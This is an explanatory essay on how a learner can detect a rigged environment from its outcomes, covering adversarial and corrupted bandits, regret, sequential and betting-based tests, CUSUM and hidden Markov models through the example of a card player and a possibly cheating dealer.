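# Detecting a Deceptive Environment from Its Outcomes, and Learning When Feedback Cannot Be Trusted

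## The question, and the kinds of environment a learner may face

People and computer programs learn a lot by trial and error, choosing repeatedly and adjusting to the results. The mathematical study of such learning goes back to work on clinical trials in the 1930s, and much of it assumes that outcomes, however noisy, come from a source with no interest in misleading anyone. Other researchers drop this assumption. They study what such a learner can find out when somebody may have rigged the outcomes or falsified the reports of them, and how well the learner can do if it never finds out.

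The example throughout is a card player. Before each hand she picks one of a few ways of playing, such as cautious or bold, and afterward she learns only whether she won. She does not see the rest of the deck or find out whether she would have won by playing differently. After an evening of losses, she wonders whether the dealer is cheating.

### Detecting, identifying, earning

Her worry combines three tasks. She may want to know whether the game is rigged, or which way of playing is best, or she may only want to leave with as much money as the game allows. Each task can be possible when another is not, so she may not need to find out whether the game is rigged before she can do the other two.

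Suppose a dealer beats a card player on every hand, whatever she does. If she should win half the time, the probability of losing forty hands in a row is below one in a trillion, so she can easily detect the deception. But no way of playing is better than any other, and she can gain only by leaving. Now suppose the dealer instead removed a few good cards from the deck before the evening began. Bold play may still beat cautious play by a steady margin, and she can discover this by counting her wins. But she can't learn from those counts that cards are missing unless she knows what a full deck would pay. She can still earn about as much as the best single way of playing would have brought, without judging whether the dealer is cheating, by using a randomised method such as the Exp3 algorithm.

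Even when the dealer is honest, identifying the best action and earning as much as possible require different strategies. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the distribution with largest mean*, contrast a doctor, who wants to heal as many patients as possible while she learns which treatment works, with a company that tests two versions of its website and accepts some lost profit as long as the test is short. The doctor should soon stop giving the treatment that looks worse, while the company should keep trying both versions until it is sure. *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (2018) explains that a method that is optimal for earning explores too slowly to identify the best action quickly, and a method that is optimal for identifying explores too aggressively to earn well. *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret* (2024) proves that a learner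 that identifies the best action while losing as little in earnings as possible needs a number of trials that grows faster than any fixed multiple of log(1/δ) as δ, the risk of naming the wrong action, shrinks.

### The bandit model and regret

The standard model of such a player is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a learner with K possible actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks an arm and collects a reward between 0 and 1. It sees only that reward and nothing about the other arms, a restriction called bandit feedback. For the card player, an arm is a way of playing, a round is a hand, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

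Total winnings are a poor measure of how well a learner is doing, since some games simply pay more than others. The usual measure is regret: how much less the learner earns than some stated comparator. In the simplest case each arm a has a fixed mean reward μ(a), the highest of these means is μ*, and the comparator is a player who always uses the best arm. Regret after T rounds is then

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

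where a_t is the learner's choice in round t. The difference Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a) is the gap of arm a, so regret is also the sum, over the poorer arms, of the gap times the number of plays. If bold play wins 48% of hands and cautious play 44%, a player who is cautious on 300 hands out of 1,000 has a regret of 300 × 0.04 = 12 hands.

This figure does not measure the player's total losses, and a player with low regret can still be ruined. She would lose more than half her hands even with no regret. Against the dealer who takes every hand, her regret is exactly zero, because no way of playing would have done better.

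Most of the theory concerns how regret grows with T. If regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If regret is linear, the learner keeps falling short by a constant average amount per round.

When the arms have no fixed means, regret is usually measured against the best single arm in hindsight, the one with the highest total over the rounds played. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, distinguish this from pseudo-regret, which is measured against the arm that is best in expectation. Some arm will often have had a lucky run, and in general that alone keeps hindsight regret from falling below the order of √T, whereas pseudo-regret in an honest game can be as low as the order of log T.

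### Four dealers

In a stochastic environment, each arm's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Here the dealer shuffles a full deck before every hand, so each way of playing has its own constant chance of winning.

An adversarial environment is the opposite extreme. The rewards may be any sequence, including one chosen to hurt the learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi introduce the case with a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every slot machine at every moment. They add that he would not set every payout to zero, because the gamblers would stay away.

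Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, proposed a model between the stochastic and adversarial ones. Rewards are drawn at random, and an adversary then alters some of them, like a dealer who shuffles properly but occasionally slips in a card of his own. The corruption level C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary made to any arm's reward in that round, including arms the learner did not play. If every reward is a win or a loss, C is the number of rounds in which the adversary reversed the result of at least one arm.

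Finally, in a non-stationary environment, the reward distributions change over time, whether or not an opponent causes the change. For example, the casino switches to a different deck at midnight for reasons unrelated to the player, and bold play stops paying. The best single arm may be a poor comparator here, so theorists often compare the learner with a sequence of arms that switches a few times.

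The classes overlap. Corruption with C = 0 is the stochastic case, and once C reaches T, corruption can replace every honest draw. A guarantee that holds for every possible sequence also holds when the outcomes are stochastic, though it is typically weaker than one derived by assuming they are.

None of the four is the same as cheating. The dealer who removed cards before the evening began and has shuffled fairly since is cheating, but the game is still stochastic. The midnight change of deck is innocent even though it changes the odds. To test for cheating, a player therefore has to know what the odds ought to be, not just whether her results look like independent draws at constant odds. Some learning algorithms check for non-stochastic behaviour. Lykouris and colleagues describe two that begin by assuming fixed distributions and switch to a more defensive method when the data stop fitting.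 Such a check could flag an innocent change of deck and would miss a constant fraud.

### Dealers who react

An oblivious adversary fixes all the rewards in advance. It may be malicious, but it doesn't respond to what the learner does. An adaptive adversary bases its choices on the learner's earlier actions. For example, a card dealer is oblivious if he stacks all the decks before the evening starts, and adaptive if he stacks each new deck based on how the player has been playing.

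Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that the distinction matters only if the learner randomises. If a player follows a fixed rule, the back-room dealer can work out every move in advance and prepare the decks to match. A learner without randomness therefore cannot guarantee sublinear regret, as *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes for the adaptive case. Randomising helps because the adversary in these models must commit before he knows the learner's current choice, unlike a dealer who hears the player's call and then deals. In the version of Lykouris and colleagues, he may know the probability of each choice but not the choice itself.

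Regret is hard to interpret against an adaptive dealer. Slivkins gives the example of a learner who always picks arm 1 while arm 2 looks consistently better, though arm 1 might have looked better had the learner always picked arm 2. A dealer who favours whatever the player is not doing produces this result. If the player is cautious, ordinary regret compares her with a bold player facing the decks stacked against a cautious one. No bold player could have faced those decks, because the dealer would have stacked them differently in response to bold play. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) addresses this problem by defining policy regret, which compares the learner's earnings with what another strategy would have earned after the adversary had reacted to it.

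### False payoffs and false reports

A dealer can cheat on a hand so that the player really loses it. Or he can play the hand fairly and lie about the result, announcing a loss while her winnings go correctly into an account she cannot inspect until the end. She sees the same thing in both cases, but her earnings differ, so her regret should be counted differently.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives an example with two arms, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. In each round the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. The learner then sees wins and losses in equal proportion whichever arm it plays, so it cannot tell the arms apart however long it plays.

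Suppose this goes on for 1,000 rounds. If the swaps affect only the reports, one arm has paid out every round, and a learner with no idea which one will miss half of those payoffs on average, a regret of 500. If the swaps affect the payoffs themselves, both arms really were fair coins, and the luckier one will finish about 13 wins ahead of the learner on average, a regret of about 13. The learner's choices and observations can be identical in both cases.

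Gupta and colleagues show that, in general, regret in true rewards must grow at least in proportion to C, the amount of corruption, even if the learner knows C beforehand. Regret in the altered rewards can stay at the order of √T whatever C is. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that the two measures of regret never differ by more than 2C. The choice of measure therefore hardly matters when only a handful of rounds are falsified, but it can determine whether a result seems promising when a sizeable share of them are.

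The right way to count regret depends on the case. Lykouris and colleagues treat the altered reward as both what the learner sees and what it gets. But one of their motivating examples is click fraud, in which bots repeatedly call up a competitor's advertisement without clicking, to make it look unattractive. Gupta and colleagues reasonably object that the advertising platform wants to do well with real customers and has no interest in the bots' behaviour. *CRIMED* (2023), an analysis of bandits with contaminated data, also treats only the observations as false and measures regret in true rewards.

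### Weighing the evidence against a dealer

Suppose now that the player does know the honest odds, an even chance on every hand, and suspects that the dealer makes her lose 60% of the time. Each hand is then like a toss of a coin that is either fair or biased. Any rule for deciding when to accuse the dealer can produce a false alarm, by accusing an honest dealer, or a missed detection, by clearing a crooked one.

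Suppose she accuses the dealer after eight or more losses in ten hands. A fair coin produces that many losses about 5.5% of the time, which is the rule's false alarm rate. The biased coin does so only 17% of the time, so the rule misses a crooked dealer in five cases out of six. If she lowers the threshold to seven losses, she misses 62% of crooked dealers but accuses 17% of honest ones. No threshold works well with ten hands. She needs more hands, and the number required grows with the inverse square of the bias.

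The likelihood ratio is a finer measure of evidence. It is the probability of her results if the dealer cheats divided by their probability if he is honest. A loss has probability 0.6 if he cheats and 0.5 if he is honest, so each loss multiplies the ratio by 1.2, and each win multiplies it by 0.8. Seven losses and three wins give 1.2⁷ × 0.8³, or about 1.8, which is only weak evidence that he cheats.

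Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, and the average contribution of one observation is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. If p is the true distribution and q its rival,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) · ln[p(x)/q(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. For the 60% coin against the fair one this is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, about 0.020 per hand. A hundred hands with the crooked dealer yield on average a log-likelihood ratio of 2.0, which corresponds to odds of about 7.5 to 1. If he is content to make her lose 55% of the time, the divergence drops to 0.005: half the bias, a quarter of the evidence.

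The divergence is not symmetric. If the dealer never lets her win, each loss adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the evidence against his honesty. If he is honest, a single win rules out the possibility that she can never win, so the divergence in that direction is infinite. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A dealer who cheats without changing the probabilities of anything she observes therefore gives her no evidence, however long she plays.

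### A standard way to earn: the upper confidence bound

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is one of the best-known methods for an honest environment with unknown odds. For each arm, the learner adds a margin for uncertainty to the average reward so far, then plays the arm with the highest total. In Slivkins's version, the margin is √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays of that arm. An arm can have the highest total because its rewards have been high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and both are good reasons to play it. Each play of an arm shrinks its margin. With very high probability, every arm's true mean stays within its margin of the observed average. As long as that holds, the learner can pick a poor arm only while the gap Δ between its true mean and the best arm's is smaller than twice its margin, which limits the learner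 to about 8 ln T / Δ² plays of that arm. For a gap of 0.2, the limit is about 1,840 plays out of 10,000, but only 2,760 out of a million.

No good method can do much better than this logarithmic growth. Kaufmann and Garivier present Lai and Robbins's 1985 result that any method with small regret in every stochastic environment of a given class must, in the long run, play a poor arm at least ln T / KL times, where KL is the divergence between that arm's distribution and the best arm's. With fewer plays, it could not rule out that the arm is the best.

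Exploring so sparingly makes it harder for a player to check her suspicions. A learner gets evidence about an arm only by playing it, so one that earns well gathers little about the arms it has dropped. If the dealer cheated on bold play during the first few dozen hands and then stopped, she may play boldly too rarely afterwards to notice. Lykouris and colleagues criticize UCB and related algorithms for basing most of their decisions on a short early phase, when a small amount of tampering can turn them against the best arm.

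### What different kinds of evidence can show

Much of the firmest knowledge about these questions comes from proofs. A proof can show that a method keeps its regret below a given bound against every dealer of a stated kind. It can also show that no method can do better, which experiments cannot do. However, a proof's assumptions may not hold in an actual game. For instance, the dealer may not commit before he hears the player's call. Many bounds also leave their constants unspecified, so they describe how fast regret grows but not how large it is after 500 hands.

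Simulations provide that sort of number. A researcher programs a dealer, runs a detector against him thousands of times and counts the false alarms and misses. The counts apply to the methods of cheating that the researcher thought of, and a real dealer may use others.

Whether people notice the deception is a separate question that only experiments with people can settle. A researcher who secretly fixes the outcomes knows the truth on every trial and can compare it with what participants say and do. But the stakes are usually small and the sessions short, and some participants arrive expecting a trick.

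Recorded cases of rigged games involve real money and cheats who were trying not to get caught, and some records include the clue that exposed the fraud. The sample is skewed, because frauds that nobody discovered are not recorded. One good case can prove that someone detected a rigged game from its results alone, but the rate at which such games go unnoticed can't be estimated even from a large collection.

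## How many outcomes it takes to expose a cheating dealer

A player who knows the honest odds can calculate in advance how many hands she needs to play to tell whether a dealer is cheating. Suppose her chance of winning a hand is 0.50 with an honest dealer, and she suspects this dealer has cut it to 0.40. If she accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest dealer and a 5% risk of clearing a cheating one, she needs about 265 hands, or four and a half hours at sixty hands an hour. If the dealer has cut her chance only to 0.49, she needs about 27,000 hands, or 450 hours.

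### Why the number grows with the inverse square

The cheating costs her a fixed number of wins per hand, so the shortfall grows in proportion to n, the number of hands. The spread due to luck grows only as √n. Over 265 hands an honest dealer gives her 132.5 wins on average and the crooked one 106, and in both cases luck moves the total by about 8 (one standard deviation). A cut-off at 119 wins lies about 1.645 standard deviations from each average, which is the distance that leaves 5% in the tail. In general, for win chances p₀ and p₁,

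n ≈ 1.645² × [√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

The square in the denominator is why a shift one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many hands.

The KL divergence gives the same law for any kind of outcome, and also a limit that no test can beat. The limit relies on the data-processing inequality: nothing the player does to her record can increase the divergence between its distribution under an honest dealer and its distribution under a crooked one. This is because the divergence of the full record equals the divergence of any summary of it plus the average divergence of whatever the summary leaves out, and that average is never negative.

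Her verdict is also a summary of the hands, so its divergence cannot exceed theirs. With 5% errors, she accuses with probability 0.95 if the dealer cheats and 0.05 if he does not, which gives the verdict a divergence of 0.95 ln 19 − 0.05 ln 19, or 2.65. Divergences add across independent hands, so n × KL must be at least 2.65, where KL is the divergence per hand. For the 0.40 dealer, KL is 0.020, so she needs at least 132 hands. For a small shift ε away from an even chance, KL is close to 2ε², so the minimum number of hands again scales as 1/ε².

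### Deciding as the hands come in

The limit of 132 is half of 265 because a player who commits to 265 hands often keeps counting long after the answer is clear. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The player updates the likelihood ratio after each hand, multiplying it by 1.2 for a loss and 0.8 for a win. She accuses the dealer when it reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, clears him when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise plays another hand.

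Each hand with the crooked dealer adds an average of 0.020 to the logarithm of the ratio, so the test takes about 2.65/0.020, or roughly 130 hands. That matches the limit, apart from a few extra hands because the ratio usually jumps a little past the threshold. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

| Her win chance | KL per hand | Hands, fixed in advance | Hands, Wald's test (average) | Dealer's average take by then |
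|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.0201 | 265 | 130 | 26 stakes |
| 0.45 | 0.0050 | 1,080 | 530 | 53 stakes |
| 0.49 | 0.0002 | 27,000 | 13,000 | 265 stakes |

The last column assumes even-money bets of one stake, on which a shift of ε costs her 2ε per hand. A dealer who cheats by less on each hand takes more in total before she catches him, because the time to detection grows faster than the theft per hand shrinks.

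How much the sequential test saves depends on the error rates. For a continuous version of the problem with equal error rates, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) proved in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that the average saving lies between 36% and 75%. At 5% errors it is 51%. The upper end is mostly theoretical, since even a 70% saving requires error rates of about two in ten million.

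These are averages, and some runs last longer than the fixed test would have. The test is slowest when her true chance of winning lies between the two hypothesized values. If she tests for 0.40 and the dealer has set her chance near 0.45, the ratio has no steady drift toward either hypothesis. She will need a little over 200 hands on average, and the test will be about equally likely to favor either hypothesis.

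### Betting against the dealer

Wald's likelihood ratio can also be read as a bettor's capital. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, proposes testing a claim about probabilities by betting against it at the odds it implies. The player starts with one unit of capital, and before each hand she bets 20% of her capital at even odds that she will lose. Losing the hand multiplies her capital by 1.2, and winning it multiplies her capital by 0.8. The likelihood ratio changes by the same factors, so her capital always equals the ratio. Shafer shows that every bet at fair odds is a likelihood ratio against some rival hypothesis, and that every likelihood ratio is such a bet.

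If the game is fair, each side bet has an expected gain of zero, so her expected capital stays at one unit whatever stopping rule she uses. Suppose she stops the first time her capital reaches 20, and let p be the probability that it ever does. Since she never stakes more than she has, her capital cannot go below zero, so its expected value is at least 20p. That expected value is also at most 1, so p is at most 1/20. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. The bound holds over an endless game, so she can check her capital after every hand, stop when she likes or resume later, and still accuse an honest dealer at most 5% of the time.

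She does not have this freedom with an ordinary p-value, which is the probability that an honest dealer would produce at least as many losses as she has seen. A 5% threshold limits her chance of a false accusation to 5% only if she fixes the number of hands beforehand. If she calculates the p-value after every hand and accuses the dealer the first time it drops to 5% or lower, that chance reaches 10% within twenty hands and approaches certainty as she keeps playing. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that this is an old problem known as "sampling to a foregone conclusion". They also cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

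Against the 0.40 dealer, her capital reaches 20 after about 150 hands on average. This is slightly slower than Wald's test because she now never declares a dealer honest, so she eventually catches any dealer who keeps cheating. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no one-sided test of this kind can average fewer than ln(1/α)/KL observations, where α is the false alarm rate. With α at 5%, the minimum average is 149 hands for the 0.40 dealer and about 15,000 for the 0.49 dealer.

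She has to choose how much to bet, and a bad choice can hide real cheating. If the dealer has cut her chance only to 0.49, staking 20% shrinks her capital by about 1.6% a hand. Staking 2% would expose him in the 15,000 hands just mentioned, but would take about 790 hands to expose a dealer who has cut her chance to 0.40. She can instead split her capital, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures. She puts half in an account from which she stakes 20% a hand and half in one from which she stakes 2%, and accuses the dealer when the two together hold 20 units. One account then has to multiply its share by 40 at most, which takes about 180 hands against the bolder cheat and 18,400 against the subtler one.

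More accounts cover more sizes of fraud. Agrawal and colleagues show that not knowing the size of the shift, Δ, unavoidably requires more hands when Δ may be arbitrarily small. The number of hands must then grow like ln ln(1/Δ)/Δ² along some sequence of ever smaller shifts. The extra factor, ln ln(1/Δ), is small in practice, about 2.2 for a shift of one in ten thousand.

The amount of capital also shows how strong the evidence is, which a verdict does not. On Shafer's rough scale, multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive.

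### A dealer who cheats only now and then

If a dealer cheats on one hand in ten, lowering the player's win chance from 0.50 to 0.40 on those hands, her overall win chance is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.49. A test on her total wins then needs about 27,000 hands to detect the cheating, as many as if he had lowered her chance to 0.49 on every hand.

A greedy dealer would cheat on the hands with the highest stakes. If the player suspects this and tests only those hands, she is again comparing 0.40 with 0.50 and needs about 265 of them. Collecting that many takes about 2,650 hands of play, a tenth of what she needed when she tested the totals. In general, when a dealer cheats on a fraction r of the hands and the player knows which ones, testing only those hands reduces the play she needs by a factor of 1/r.

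She must pick the suspicious hands before she sees how they went, since anyone who searches a long record will find some group of hands that went badly. She can still test several suspicions at once by splitting her capital among them. If she has twenty (high stakes, late hours, a certain deck and so on), she can give each its own account with a twentieth of the capital. The account for the correct suspicion must then multiply its money by 400 instead of 20. Since ln 400 is twice ln 20, this only doubles the number of high-stake hands she needs, from about 150 to about 300.

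A more careful dealer would choose which hands to cheat on at random, regardless of the stakes or anything else the player can see. Her results would then be independent draws with a 0.49 chance of winning, and she could not isolate a group of hands where he cheats more often. But he could no longer target the most profitable hands.

### Cheating that starts partway, or comes and goes

The tests so far use every hand of the evening, which is a weakness if the dealer was honest for most of it. A thousand honest hands lower the logarithm of her likelihood ratio by about 20 on average. If he then cuts her chance of winning a hand to 0.40, she needs nearly 1,200 more hands to make up that drop and reach the threshold for accusing him.

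The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, removes this dead weight. It adds up the same steps, +0.18 for a loss and −0.22 for a win, but whenever the sum would fall below zero it resets it to zero:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + step).

Earlier honest hands no longer offset later evidence of cheating. With an alarm level of 5, CUSUM detects the 0.40 dealer about 200 hands after he starts cheating, however long he was honest before. If the test runs indefinitely, chance alone will eventually trigger a false alarm at any level, so its users report the average time between false alarms instead of a false alarm rate. At level 5, that average is roughly 8,000 honest hands. Raising the level makes false alarms much rarer and detection only a little slower, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the level while the detection delay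 grows linearly.

CUSUM is designed to detect a single lasting change. For a casino that switches back and forth, textbooks use the "occasionally dishonest casino" model. The casino usually rolls a fair die but sometimes switches to a loaded one that lands on six half the time. In the usual version, before each roll, it switches from fair to loaded with probability 0.05 and from loaded to fair with probability 0.1. This is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state (here, the die in use) changes at random with probabilities that depend only on its present value, and each state produces outcomes with its own probabilities.

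The gambler can track which die is in use by repeating two steps for each roll. She first adjusts her probability that the die is loaded to allow for a possible switch, then updates it according to how likely each die was to produce the number rolled. She starts at 33%, because the loaded die is in play a third of the time in the long run. One six raises this to 60%, a second in a row to 79% and a third to 89%. If the next roll is not a six, the probability falls to 71%. To judge whether the casino has a loaded die at all, she compares the probability of her whole record of rolls under this model with its probability under a single fair die.

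The model uses the order of the rolls. A stretch with the loaded die lasts ten rolls on average, so sixes cluster more than they would if the casino used the same die throughout. A count of sixes alone misses this clustering. If the casino chose a die independently for each roll, the extra clustering would disappear and the order would add no information to the count.

### What a bare record of wins loses

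The data-processing inequality also gives the player a reason to record which hands had high stakes. In the diluted fraud, a record that marks those hands has a divergence of 0.0020 per hand, compared with 0.0002 for a plain list of wins and losses, so leaving out the stakes loses nine tenths of the evidence.

The cards can provide even more evidence. In a simple game, the player and dealer each draw one card from their own deck, shuffled before every hand. The higher rank wins even money, aces count high, and ties return the stakes. The dealer has replaced the aces of spades and hearts in the player's deck with extra twos of the same suits. This lowers the player's chance of winning from 46.2% to 42.6%, raises her chance of losing from 46.2% to 49.7%, and gives the house an average gain of about 7% of her stakes. If she uses Wald's method to test for exactly this trick, the number of hands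 she needs depends heavily on what she records about each one.

| What she writes down | KL per hand | Hands before she accuses him (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and suit of her card | 0.053 | 65 |
| Rank only | 0.020 | 140 |
| Money won or lost | 0.0027 | nearly 1,000 |

With the full record, each doubled two that appears multiplies the ratio by 2. Five of them take it past 19, and one appears every 13 hands on average. A player who sees only the money won or lost can't distinguish a loss caused by a missing ace from any other loss.

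A one-bit record need not lose that much information. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that when the observer may choose which yes-or-no question to record about each sample, the number of samples needed rises at most by a roughly logarithmic factor. Here, if she recorded only whether her card was a two, each hand would yield 0.009, over three times as much as the money does. Wins and losses are less informative because the rules of the game determine what they record, and those rules were not designed to detect this fraud.

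A player who doesn't know which trick to look for can use a general test. *A Holistic Statistical Test for Fairness in Video Poker* (Kleiner, 2014) describes one for a machine game in which the player is dealt five cards and may exchange any of them once. A program works out the optimal way to play each hand. The test counts how often each of ten results occurs, from a losing hand to a royal flush, and compares these observed counts (O) with the expected counts (E) using the chi-square statistic, the sum of (O − E)²/E. It classifies a machine as unfair if the statistic exceeds 95% of those from simulated fair machines, so a fair machine fails 5% of the time.

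Kleiner then simulated a rigged machine that, whenever the player was dealt a pair, cut the chance of drawing another card of that rank to 95% of its proper value. This earned the house about $9,650 extra per million one-dollar games, and the test detected it 66% of the time with a million games and every time with ten million. Cutting the chance only to 99% earned about $2,320 extra per million games, and the test detected it 32% of the time with a hundred million games.

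The last figure is hard to reconcile with the first. Cheating a fifth as strong should take about 25 times as many games to expose, but the test did worse even though Kleiner allowed a hundred times as many. His fair machines exceeded a statistic of 28.6 one time in twenty, whereas the textbook value for ten categories is 16.9, so his expected counts may have been slightly off. The detection rates are best treated as rough estimates.

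A calculation for the same trick shows that the number of games needed to detect it depends heavily on what the tester records. A tester who looks only at what happens after a kept pair must distinguish an 11.9% chance of drawing a match from the fair 12.5%. With 5% error rates, that takes about 32,000 pairs, which a machine deals in around 80,000 games. Kleiner suggests a test based only on the total payoff and suspects that it would be very effective, but didn't try it. For this trick it would need about 600,000 games if a royal flush pays 250 times the stake, and over two million if it pays 800 times, because rare jackpots obscure the steady loss. But unlike the pair test, a payoff test doesn't require anyone to guess the trick, because a house that cheats for profit must lower the player's average payoff somehow.

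### What a rejection proves

When the player's capital reaches 20, she has evidence against a particular set of probabilities. Besides the dealer's honesty, she has assumed that the hands are independent, that she recorded the results and calculated the honest odds correctly, and that she played the way those odds require. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, makes a related complaint about Shafer's proposal and asks for real examples in which the assumptions behind the sampling model are uncertain.

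Kleiner's test, for example, bases its expected counts on optimal play, which by his own account few if any people could manage without detailed tables. A person who plays slightly worse will complete fewer good hands on an honest machine, and with enough games the test will classify that machine as unfair. Larger samples make this problem worse, because a record long enough to reveal a one-point shift in the odds will also reveal a one-point mistake in the player's model.

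The probability of cheating after the test depends on its probability beforehand. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré imagines a stranger who turns up a king on his first deal at écarté, a French card game. An honest dealer does so one time in eight, and the formula usually taught gives a probability of 8/9 that the stranger is a cardsharp. That result treats a cardsharp as certain to turn up a king and, as Poincaré points out, depends on the unstated assumption that the stranger had an even chance of being one beforehand. Poincaré calls this assumption absurd, since nobody would sit down to play with such a man. If one dealer in a thousand cheats, the probability is below 1% even after the king.

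He also mentions a stranger who turns up six kings in ten deals. An honest dealer would turn up at least six about one time in 2,000. The likelihood ratio in favor of cheating is highest, at about 530, for a cardsharp who turns up a king 60% of the time. Even that ratio would raise a prior probability of cheating of one in a thousand to only about 35%.

A player who starts out thinking that cheating is unlikely can still detect it with moderately more hands. To become 95% sure that a dealer has cut her chance of winning to 0.40, a player who began at one in a thousand needs about 490 hands on average, against about 150 for one who began undecided. The number of extra hands can also depend on which kind of dealer is rare. An example from Pensia and colleagues can be applied to a dealer who may have removed every ace. If such dealers are rare, the player needs a long run without aces before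 she believes he is cheating, and the length of that run grows with the logarithm of the rarity. If honest dealers are rare, the wait does not grow with their rarity, because a single ace shows that the dealer did not remove them all.

If two explanations predict the same results, no number of hands can tell them apart. Suppose that before play she gave a probability of 98% to a fair game, 1% to a crook who cuts her chance of winning to 0.40, and 1% to a faulty shuffling machine with the same effect. When the likelihood ratio against fairness reaches 20, the fair game still has 71% and the other two have about 14% each. At a ratio of 1,000, the fair game is down to 5% and the crook and the machine are at 48% each. More hands of the same kind will keep those two equal. To separate them, she needs results that they predict differently, such as whether she wins less often when the stakes are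 high, since a faulty machine's errors wouldn't depend on her bet.

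## What missing or uninformative feedback can tell a learner

Until now the player has seen the result of every hand. Suppose instead that she learns the results only from a screen that sometimes stays blank, and that her winnings go into an account she can't check until the end of the evening. With an honest dealer, the screen fails on 5% of hands. A dishonest dealer blanks it on 30% of hands, regardless of who won. After 20 hands, the screen has been blank four times.

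A blank is six times as likely with the dishonest dealer, so each one multiplies the odds that he is dishonest by 6. Each announced result multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. The four blanks and sixteen results together multiply them by 6⁴ × 0.737¹⁶, which is about 10. If she started out 50% sure that he was dishonest, she should now be about 91% sure. If she started at 1%, she should now be at about 9%. If both dealers blanked the screen equally often, every factor would be 1, and twenty blanks in a row would leave her odds unchanged.

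Silence is therefore evidence exactly when its probability differs between the rival hypotheses. Even a count of blanks that looks high can favor the hypothesis that the dealer is honest. If an honest dealer produces an average of one blank in 20 hands and a dishonest dealer produces six, then two blanks favor honesty by nearly seven to one.

Hiding results can also expose a cheat faster than his winnings do. If he blanks the screen this often, each hand adds 0.32 on average to the log-likelihood ratio. That is about sixteen times as much as wins and losses added per hand when a dealer had cut the player's chance of winning to 0.40.

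### Absence of evidence

In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober applied the same rule to the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. His main example is a missing fossil. Biologists compare the hypothesis that two species share an ancestor with the hypothesis that they arose separately. Intermediate forms must once have existed if the species share an ancestor, but are unlikely to have existed if they arose separately.

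Suppose, for illustration, that separate ancestry gives intermediate forms a 10% chance of having existed, and that a search has a 1% chance of turning up a fossil of a form that existed. A find then has a probability of 1% under common ancestry and 0.1% under separate ancestry, so it favors common ancestry by ten to one. Finding nothing has a probability of 99% under common ancestry and 99.9% under separate ancestry, so it favors separate ancestry by only 1.009 to one. A missing fossil is therefore evidence that the form never existed, but it would take about 250 independent failures to offset a single find.

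The absence of an observation can also provide no evidence. Sober uses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, in which a fishing net with wide holes catches only large fish. The net would catch no small fish whether or not the lake had any, so their absence from the catch is no evidence about what is in the lake.

Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that absence can count as evidence even when researchers did not strongly expect to find something. Geologists who study the distant past often treat missing evidence as meaningful even though they had little hope of finding any. He argues that they are right to do so because the absence gives them a starting point for investigating related hypotheses. The likelihood rule is consistent with this, since it counts any difference in probability, however small. A ratio of 1.009 justifies hardly any change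 of mind, but the player can still follow Brewer's proposal and have someone check the screen after a few blanks.

Before each hand, her probability that the dealer is dishonest must equal the average of her probabilities after a blank and after an announcement, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If she starts at 50%, she expects a blank with probability 17.5%. A blank would raise her probability to 85.7% and an announcement would lower it to 42.4%, so the weighted average is 0.175 × 0.857 + 0.825 × 0.424 = 0.50. The general rule, given in an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, is that if seeing something would raise the probability of a hypothesis, failing to see it must lower that probability.

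Suspicious people sometimes break this rule. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was a most ominous sign. Sabotage would surely have alarmed him too. Its absence could have made him suspect a coordinated plot more and scattered saboteurs less, but it could not consistently have raised his estimate of the total probability of disloyalty.

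### Why the player has to model the reporting

So far the dishonest dealer has blanked the screen without regard to who won. He can mislead her more by choosing which results to hide. Suppose she wins 40% of hands, and he announces every win but blanks the screen after half of her losses. In a hundred hands, she sees on average 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 blanks. Every announcement is true, but if she ignores the blanks, she will think she wins about 57% of hands and mistake a losing game for a winning one.

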